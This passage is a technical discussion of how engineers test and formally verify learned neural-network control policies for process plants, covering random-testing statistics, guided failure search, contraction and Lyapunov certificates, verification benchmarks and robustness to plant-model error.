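If the failure rate p is 5 percent, the probability of 59 passes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. An engineer who sees 59 straight passes can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299 straight passes, and below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. After n passes without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

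This calculation does not depend on the number of variables, so 299 tests are enough whether there are three or sixty. For the tank, they would take a little over six days, about as long as the 288-test grid of setpoints and inlet temperatures described earlier. The grid gives no confidence limit of this kind, because the engineer chose its points in advance.

The result holds only for the distribution of conditions from which the engineer drew the tests. Suppose the small loop fails any test with a setpoint above 70 °C. If the engineer draws setpoints from 40 to 70 °C, every test will pass, and the result will be correct for that range. If the draws reflect past operation, and only 1 percent of past setpoints were above 70 °C, the probability of passing all 59 tests is about 55 percent. The 5 percent limit would still be correct, but if the plant later switches to a product made at 75 °C,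 every setpoint change will fail.

Even a low failure rate may be too high for a plant that runs continuously. At 20 setpoint changes a day, a rate of 1 percent means a failure about every five days. The tests also have to use the same version of the policy throughout and a definition of failure chosen beforehand. An engineer who changes the policy after a failure but still counts the earlier passes loses the guarantee.

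### Searching for failures

Random tests are an inefficient way to find rare failures. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained four policies for standard simulated tasks and ran each one 100,000 times from random starting conditions. They then measured how many tests it took to find a first failure, averaged over 20 attempts. Their method spreads tests far apart and starts with the conditions an engineer expects to be hardest. The third column below is calculated from the failure rates in the second.

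| Task | Failures in 100,000 tests | Probability of passing 299 random tests | Random tests to first failure | Prioritised tests to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 226 | 51% | 492 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 164 | 61% | 533 | 70 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 56 | 85% | 2,177 | 444 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 112 | 72% | 1,261 | 525 |

All four policies can fail, but their failure rates are far below 1 percent, so each would probably pass 299 random tests. In the three simpler tasks, many failures formed clusters, so a user who often operated in one of those clusters would see a failure rate much higher than average.

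The prioritised method worked best where the engineer's expectation was right. For the valley car, Lin and colleagues expected the hardest starts to be in the middle of the range, but the failures were slightly to one side. Another method, guided by low rewards, found a failure there after 96 tests on average. It needed 2,341 tests on the pole task, almost five times as many as random testing, because every successful run on that task earns the same reward and the method could not use rewards to guide its search.

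Kang and colleagues ran a longer comparison, giving random testing and five guided methods 12 hours each on three simulated tasks. The table gives the number of distinct crashes and, in brackets, their share of all tests.

| Task | Random testing | Best guided method |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley | 5,731 (0.9%) | 5,861 (1.3%) |
| Walking on two legs | 8,026 (1.8%) | 11,945 (3.3%) |
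| Driving in a city | 157 (6.6%) | 291 (15.2%) |

Random testing found more crashes than four of the five guided methods on the first two tasks, largely because it spends no time choosing tests. On the walking task, it ran almost 445,000 tests, while the slowest guided method ran about 7,400. This advantage would disappear on a real plant, where each test takes the same time however the engineer chose it. The share of tests that reveal a crash would then matter more, and the best guided method had a higher share than random testing on every task.

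The best guided method in Kang and colleagues' study is an updated version of the one that did badly on the pole task in Lin and colleagues' comparison. The two studies measured different things, and a search for many crashes can benefit from staying near the first one it finds. Kang and colleagues also reported that different methods rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions, so combining methods is safer than relying on one.

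A crash counted only if a second, more reliable policy completed the same task from the same conditions. This removes cases that no controller could handle. In a process plant, a well-tuned PID controller could serve as the second policy.

The largest gains came when few tests could be run. Xu and colleagues allowed only 50 simulator runs per search. They first used the policy's training log to train a model that predicts how an episode will unfold, then used the model to select the conditions most likely to cause a failure. The best combination of model and search found, on average, 14.5 new failures in a parking task, 21.5 with a humanoid robot and 12.2 in a driving task. Random testing found fewer than one in each of the parking and driving tasks, and at most four with the humanoid. Ranking 3,000 candidate conditions took about 30 seconds and required no simulator runs.

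All of these tasks were simulated, and none involved a process plant. A guided search of a plant simulator can find faults without testing the plant, but checking a failure that exists only in the simulator wastes a plant test, and the search misses faults that the simulator leaves out.

Guided and random tests also support different conclusions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) defines falsification as showing that at least one starting state leads to a violation of the specification, so the search need not be exhaustive. But if a guided search finds no violation, the engineer cannot use the formula for random passes, because the search did not draw its tests from normal operating conditions.

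Passing random tests does not limit how bad the worst case can be. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) examines neural networks running on simulated wave-based hardware with small manufacturing errors. For each of 120 networks, the researchers tested 1,000 random devices that met the specification, then searched for a worse one. They found one every time, with an error between 1.06 and 2.71 times the largest in the random sample. These networks were not controllers, but the same statistical limit applies to any system. After 1,000 random passes, the failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, and the worst conditions may lie within that fraction.

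### Reading the policy before testing the plant

Testing a plant is slow and can disrupt production, but the policy is a computer program, so an engineer can calculate its action for any combination of inputs without running a plant test. The engineer can then use the results to decide where plant tests would be most informative.

For the small loop, the engineer could calculate the heater setting for every setpoint and temperature between 40 and 80 °C in steps of 0.1 °C. An ordinary computer can process these 160,801 combinations in seconds. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the local gains, which would show that the gain jumps at 70 °C to a value above the loop's limit. The engineer can calculate that limit from a step test of the plant alone. The obvious first test is therefore a small step at 75 °C, followed by steps across 70 °C in both directions, and then one at 60 °C to confirm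 the expected behaviour in the normal range.

The calculation has to include combinations away from steady state. Otherwise the engineer would miss that a policy like the one in the previous section reacts more strongly to errors above 10 °C, and would not know to test a large step.

Calculated gains also contain no measurement noise. In the smooth version of the small loop, they would clearly show the gain rising below 70 °C. In a plant step test from 60 to 65 °C, thermometer noise would probably hide that rise.

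Engineers still need physical knowledge of the plant, because its gain may vary too. In a pH loop, even a policy with constant gain would need tests on the steep part of the titration curve. The engineer should therefore multiply the policy's local gain by an estimate of the plant's gain, and test where the product is highest, where it is lowest and where it changes fastest. The engineer can use this product to choose where to test first, but not to replace the tests, since the kicked oscillator never settled from many starting states even though all its local models were stable.

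Each added input multiplies the number of combinations in a full grid, just as it multiplies the number of plant tests. A policy that receives the last 30 temperatures would need far more combinations than any computer could process. The engineer can instead calculate the gains at states recorded in the plant's logs, or use an optimizer to search for inputs where the gain is unusually large. However, the logs cover only states the plant has already visited, and the optimizer may return inputs that could never occur in the plant, such as temperatures that jump by 30 °C between samples.

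Offline calculation can also save some test results after retraining. The engineer feeds the measurements from an old plant test into the new version, sample by sample, and compares its actions with the recorded ones. If every action is identical, the new version would have produced the same record on the same plant, so the old result still holds for that test. If any action differs, the old record no longer applies after the first difference, and the engineer has to repeat the test on the plant.

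## What can carry evidence beyond the tested points

To extend a test result to untested conditions, an engineer has to know a property that holds there too. In a linear loop, that property is superposition. For a learned policy, the engineer has to prove a different one, usually by calculating from the network's weights and a model of the plant. It may apply to the whole loop, such as settling at the same temperature from every starting state, or only to the policy, such as a limit on how far its action can differ from a linear controller's.

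### Repairing the small loop

The policy with two added ReLU units failed above 70 °C because its gain there was 9.5, and the loop's limit is 9. Suppose the engineer lowers the weight on the added units from 7.5 to 5:

u = r + 2 × (r − y) + 5 × [max(0, r − 70) − max(0, y − 70)]

The gain above 70 °C is now 7. A one-degree increase in the present temperature changes the next temperature by 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 degrees if the present temperature is below 70 °C, and by 0.8 − 0.2 × 7 = −0.6 degrees if it is above.

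By the earlier argument for loops with one state variable, the difference between any two temperatures under the same setpoint shrinks at every sample to at most 0.6 times its previous size.

Every setpoint is still a steady state, and this limit does not depend on the setpoint or the initial difference. The water therefore converges to every setpoint after a step of any size. A constant load adds the same amount to both temperatures and cancels in their difference, so the loop also settles under every constant load, although not exactly at the setpoint.

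The same factor limits the settling time. Since 0.6⁸ is about 0.017, the remaining error falls below 2 percent of the step size in at most eight samples if the heater stays within its limits. At a limit, the heater's output no longer changes with temperature and the factor rises to 0.8, so the worst case for any setpoint from 0 to 100 °C is 18 samples.

The repair does not restore superposition, however, and the shape of the response still depends on where the step starts and ends. None of these three steps reaches a heater limit:

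| Sample | 60 to 62 °C | 75 to 77 °C | 79 to 69 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 78.2 | 64 |
| 2 | 61.68 | 76.28 | 67 |
| 3 | 61.87 | 77.43 | 68.2 |
| 4 | 61.95 | 76.74 | 68.68 |

The first response has no overshoot, the second overshoots by 60 percent of the step, and the third by 50 percent. An engineer who needs a limit on overshoot has to prove or test it separately.

### Contraction and incremental stability

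The repaired loop is contracting, which means that any two trajectories under the same inputs move closer together, whatever their starting states. Incremental stability is a closely related property that also compares trajectories under different inputs. It limits the difference between two outputs to a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs, plus a term that depends on the starting states.

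*Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems based on Incremental Stability* (Koelewijn, Tóth and Nijmeijer, 2019) explains why engineers need this stronger property for setpoints. The usual analysis shows that the size of the output is at most a multiple of the size of the input, which guarantees good behaviour only around the origin. The loop can still behave badly at other setpoints and loads, as the earlier example with a load of −7 showed. In a linear time-invariant loop the two properties are equivalent, so a guarantee at one operating point covers the others.

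A theorem also relates incremental stability to local models. The incremental limit holds if and only if the linearization along every possible trajectory satisfies the same limit. Small step tests at steady states check this condition only for constant trajectories.

A contracting loop can still amplify some inputs. In the repaired loop, two setpoint schedules that never differ by more than 1 °C can produce temperatures that differ by up to 4 °C. For example, alternating the setpoint between 79.5 and 80.5 °C at every sample drives the water between 78 and 82 °C.

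The factor of 4 is also a sensitivity limit, which engineers need to decide how closely to space tests. If a schedule stays within 0.1 °C of a tested one, the response from the same starting temperature will be within 0.4 °C of the recorded response.

### Contraction with more state variables

With several state variables, as the counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture showed, the local models also have to share a measure of distance under which they all shrink deviations. The measure may vary from state to state, but the same one has to apply to every trajectory. If d is the distance between two trajectories and c is a positive rate, contraction in continuous time means

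d(t) ≤ e⁻ᶜᵗ × d(0)

Finding a suitable measure of distance by hand is difficult. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train one neural network to control the plant and another to supply the measure. During training, their software calculates guaranteed bounds, valid throughout a region, on each entry of a matrix that describes how distances change. If no matrix within those bounds lets distances grow, the whole region passes without sampling.

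They applied this to a model of a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, that has ten state variables. Checking every combination of limits for a 10-by-10 matrix would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, more than 10³⁰, but a known theorem reduces this to 1,024. Training the policy and the measure and verifying a ten-dimensional region took less than ten minutes. The number of checks doubles with each added state variable, so 20 variables would require about a million checks and 30 about a billion.

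This kind of calculation can fail to prove contraction even when the loop is contracting, because the calculated limits may be wider than the true range. In a small example, Harapanahalli and colleagues calculate the same quantity from two equivalent formulas. One gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5 and the other from −5 to 0. Only the second proves contraction, which requires that the quantity never be positive.

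Dividing the region into smaller pieces also tightens the limits. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) describes a method that checks each piece separately and subdivides any piece where the proof fails. The paper's example is an inverted pendulum with a neural controller.

These proofs apply only while trajectories stay inside the verified region. The definition that Harapanahalli and colleagues use does not require the loop to stay there, so an engineer has to show that separately. Contraction also does not ensure that the plant settles at its setpoint. For a plant modelled by a recurrent network, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) addresses this by adding a slow accumulated-error term to a contracting loop.

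### Lyapunov certificates

A Lyapunov function assigns an energy-like number to every state of the loop. It is zero at the desired steady state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. If an engineer can find such a function for a region that trajectories cannot leave, the loop returns to the steady state from anywhere in that region.

The policy that overreacts to errors above 10 °C is a simple example. The next error is 24 − 2e when the current error e is between 10 and 24 °C, and 0.4e when it is smaller. The Lyapunov function here is V = |e|, the size of the error.

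1. For errors up to 10 °C in either direction, V falls to 0.4 times its value at every sample.
2. For errors between 10 and 23.9 °C, the change in V is |24 − 2e| − e. This is −6 at one end and −0.1 at the other.
3. The graph of this change curves upward or is straight everywhere, so its highest value is at one of the ends. V therefore falls throughout the interval, and by symmetry also for negative errors.

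These calculations prove that every error up to 23.9 °C dies out, which no number of small step tests could show. The starting states covered by the proof form a certified region of attraction, which here almost reaches the true limit of 24 °C.

With more state variables, the engineer must also ensure that the state cannot leave the region where V falls. A state near one side of a box could move outside it, to a point where V is lower but nobody has checked what happens next. To prevent this, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, find the lowest value of V in a border around the box, wide enough to contain every state reachable in one step. The certified region is the part of the box where V is below that value. V keeps falling from there, so the state can never land in the border.

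In one method, a policy first learns to imitate a linear controller, then trains together with a neural Lyapunov function V. The verifier divides the box of states into cells. In each cell, an optimizer searches for the largest one-step change in V, and the cell passes if that change is negative. The optimizer represents each ReLU unit exactly, with a variable for whether it is on or off, and bounds a curved plant equation with straight lines above and below it. A pass therefore proves that V decreases from every state in the cell under the plant equations, but a cell may fail only because the lines are too far apart.

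They leave out a small neighbourhood of the steady state, where V hardly changes and numerical errors matter. Another method has to cover this gap. For example, an engineer can analyse the linearization there and calculate how far its conclusions extend.

### Why proofs are hard to compute

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, stress that a network can meet the Lyapunov conditions at every sampled state and still violate them elsewhere. Their software lists the linear regions of a ReLU Lyapunov function and checks each one. Because the function is linear within each region, checking the region's corners is enough to prove that it is positive there. A further search shows whether the function decreases as the plant's state evolves under its exact nonlinear equations.

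In one example, there are two state variables, each between −10 and 10, and a candidate function with eight units. The loop is stable, but the candidate violates the conditions in ten of its sixteen regions. A failed certificate is therefore not evidence that the loop is unstable. The software returns the states where the conditions fail, the network trains on them, and the software checks the new function.

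Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such a function is co-NP-complete. One state is enough to show that a function is invalid, but no known method can confirm every valid function in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding whether a loop is stable is NP-hard in general, even when its neural network has only one unit.

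These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. Detailleur and colleagues describe a ReLU unit with input x and output y exactly, using three polynomial conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y × (y − x) = 0. An optimizer can combine these conditions with a polynomial model of the plant and search for a Lyapunov function directly. The usual S-shaped activations satisfy no polynomial equation, so Detailleur and colleagues introduce substitutes that do and that keep the main properties of the originals.

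### What verification software can prove

An annual competition tests neural network verification software on the same set of problems. For each problem, a program must either prove that a property holds for every input in a given set or return an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for two control benchmarks.

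| Property | Inputs | Network parameters | Region checked | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Lyapunov function falls | 6 | 275 | 80 rings, each between two levels of the function | 68 | 12 |
| The state stays within safety limits | 2 to 6 | about 1,000 to 4,000 | The whole bounded state space, in 12 cases | 6 | 6 |

The first benchmark tests a neural controller for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Two programs, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, resolved all 80 cases, with an average time limit of about half a minute per case. The other programs with listed results found at most nine of the counterexamples and proved nothing. Three programs resolved every case in the second benchmark, which includes linear and nonlinear control tasks. This benchmark tests whether the loop can leave a safe set, but a loop can stay in that set without ever settling.

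Both benchmarks are small by process-control standards. In a sampled loop, each sample of dead time adds a state variable, because the model has to store an action that has not yet taken effect. With one-minute sampling, ten minutes of dead time therefore adds ten state variables, more than either benchmark has in total.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. In the competition's regular track, Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, one of the stronger programs, and 1 from α,β-CROWN. They describe machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would let an engineer confirm a certificate without trusting the program that produced it.

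### Staying close to a controller that already works

Another approach starts from a controller already proven stable and limits how far the network can deviate from it. Li and You analyse networks that imitate a predictive controller on a known linear plant with constraints. If the network's action is always close enough to the predictive controller's, the loop converges to a small region around the steady state. They prove that the size of this region is proportional to the largest imitation error, whereas an earlier analysis gave a size proportional only to the square root of that error. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore shrinks the guaranteed region a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

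The network must also respect the actuator's limits. When the original action is at a limit, even a tiny imitation error could push the network's output past it, so Li and You train the network on actions moved slightly inside the limits. They also calculate a network size sufficient for a given accuracy. They show that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, so an engineer still has to verify the trained network's error.

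The small loop's original linear controller shows how such an error accumulates. Suppose the network's heater setting differs from the linear controller's by at most 3. Each error changes the next temperature by at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 °C, and its effect then shrinks to 0.4 times its size at every sample. All the errors together can therefore move the water by at most

0.6 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = 1 °C

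Engineers can build this limit into the policy by keeping the linear controller and letting a network add a correction of at most 3 in either direction. One step test with the correction switched off then predicts the response to every setpoint schedule to within 1 °C, whatever the network has learned. Of the properties discussed here, this comes closest to replacing superposition, because it limits the whole response, not just its final value. The prediction holds only if the plant is linear and the heater stays within its limits.

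If the engineer limits the added units of the unrepaired policy in this way, the loop still cannot settle at 80 °C, because small deviations from that temperature grow. But the water swings only about 0.43 °C either side of the setpoint, instead of between 68.5 and 90.4 °C.

The same calculation works for loops with several state variables. In the tank under PID control, a correction of up to 2 percentage points of heater power can move the temperature at most about 0.86 °C from the linear prediction.

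Limiting the correction keeps it small even when a large one would help. An engineer who wants the policy to react gently to small errors and strongly to large ones may find a limit of 3 units too low. Doubling the limit also doubles the uncertainty in the predicted response.

### Limits on slope

An engineer can instead limit how steeply the policy reacts without limiting the size of its action. If the heater's gain on temperature in the small loop always stays between 0 and 7, the factor stays between −0.6 and 0.8, so the loop contracts under every such policy. The proof uses only the slope limits, so it still holds after retraining if the new policy obeys them.

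Some network designs guarantee such slope limits for any weights that training produces. In the design that Ledesma Martin and Pauli use, the distance between two outputs always stays between fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs. They apply it to the Lyapunov function, not the controller, but it shows that training can respect exact slope limits.

With more state variables, safe slope limits can be much stricter. In Heath and colleagues' counterexample, a controller with slopes between 0 and 2.1 can make a plant with two state variables cycle forever. The circle criterion is a standard test that proves stability for all controllers within given slope limits. For this plant, it guarantees contraction only if the slope stays between 0 and about 0.079.

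A controller with a gain of only 0.079 does little to counter disturbances. A constant load of 1 moves its output by about 11, compared with about 0.47 when the gain is 2.1. More elaborate proofs may allow steeper slopes, but none could cover every controller with slopes up to 2.1.

### When the plant differs from the model

The proofs for the small loop assume that the plant's equation has coefficients of exactly 0.8 and 0.2, where 0.2 is the input gain. Above 70 °C, the repaired policy multiplies deviations by 0.8 − 7 × (input gain). If the true input gain is about 0.257, which is 29 percent higher than the engineer believes, this factor reaches −1 and the loop can no longer settle there. The original linear controller would remain stable up to an input gain of 0.9.

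Tests below 70 °C could mislead the tester. With an input gain of 0.26, deviations above 70 °C grow by 2 percent per sample, but those below 70 °C shrink to 0.28 of their size each sample instead of 0.4, so the loop settles faster than before. The water would also settle at 65 °C instead of 60 °C, which should make the tester suspicious. An accumulated-error term would correct the temperature, and the only remaining sign of the problem would be a lower heater setting than the model predicts.

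A proof that treats the plant model as exact may be no more reliable beyond the tested conditions than a step test, because the model also comes from tests at a few conditions. In Bloor and colleagues' reactor study, for example, the effect of heating can reverse near the maximum, so a proof based on a model fitted at lower concentrations could certify a controller that fails there.

The usual approach is to prove the property for a whole range of plants. If the small loop's first number lies between 0.75 and 0.85 and its input gain between 0.17 and 0.23, the repaired policy's factor is at most 0.86 in magnitude, so the loop contracts for every plant in this range. The plant can also be nonlinear, as long as its local slopes stay within these limits at every temperature and heater setting.

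*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) derives such a range from plant data. It assumes that the plant's equation is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. If the data are varied enough and free of error, they determine the weights exactly. Otherwise, many sets of weights fit the data, and a robust version of the method looks for one policy and one Lyapunov function that work for all of them. The guarantee covers a bounded set of states and requires a complete list of functions. For the heated tank, a list without the product of flow and temperature would be incomplete if the flow varied.

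The plant model can also be a neural network trained on plant data. In *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) find policies and Lyapunov functions for such models, and the quadrotor benchmark also uses a network as its plant. The resulting proofs apply only to the network, so the engineer still needs a limit on how far the real plant can differ from it.

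A margin covers only the kinds of error that the engineer included. Suppose the heater's effect arrives one sample late. The loop is then stable only if the policy's gain is below 5. The loop would still settle at temperatures below 70 °C, where the gain is 2, but deviations would grow by about 18 percent per sample above 70 °C. The margin doesn't cover this delay because no values of the two numbers within the chosen ranges represent it.

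### What to test once there is a proof

When a certificate has a margin, the tester uses plant tests to check whether the plant satisfies the assumptions of the proof. There are far fewer of these assumptions than the huge number of conditions the tester would otherwise have to search for bad responses.

For the small loop, the engineer can switch off the policy, let the water settle and raise the heater setting. The first reading after the change gives the input gain, and the following readings give the other number by showing how quickly the water approaches its new temperature. If a reading does not move, there is a delay. The test can detect this delay at 50 °C, even though it makes the loop unstable only above 70 °C.

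The heater step has to be large enough to measure the input gain more precisely than the margin, which is 15 percent in either direction. If the thermometer is accurate to 0.1 °C, the measured change can be wrong by 0.2 °C. A heater step of 5 should warm the water by 1 °C at the first sample, so it gives the gain only to within 20 percent. A step of 10 gives it to within 10 percent, which is enough to confirm the range if the measured value is close to 0.2.

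The engineer should repeat the test at low, medium and high heater settings, and wherever physical knowledge suggests that the plant may change. These tests are still local, so the engineer relies on physics for the conditions between them. That is more reasonable for the plant than for the policy, whose gain can change for no physical reason. But the engineer knows the policy's weights exactly, so a proof can account for every jump in its gain.

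Operators can keep checking while the plant runs. At each sample, the model and its margin give a range for the next temperature, and if readings repeatedly fall outside it, the proof no longer applies. After maintenance, one heater step may be enough to find a problem. If a contractor installs a heater 30 percent more powerful, a step of 10 warms the water by 2.6 °C at the first sample instead of 2 °C, and the engineer can see this before the policy runs above 70 °C.
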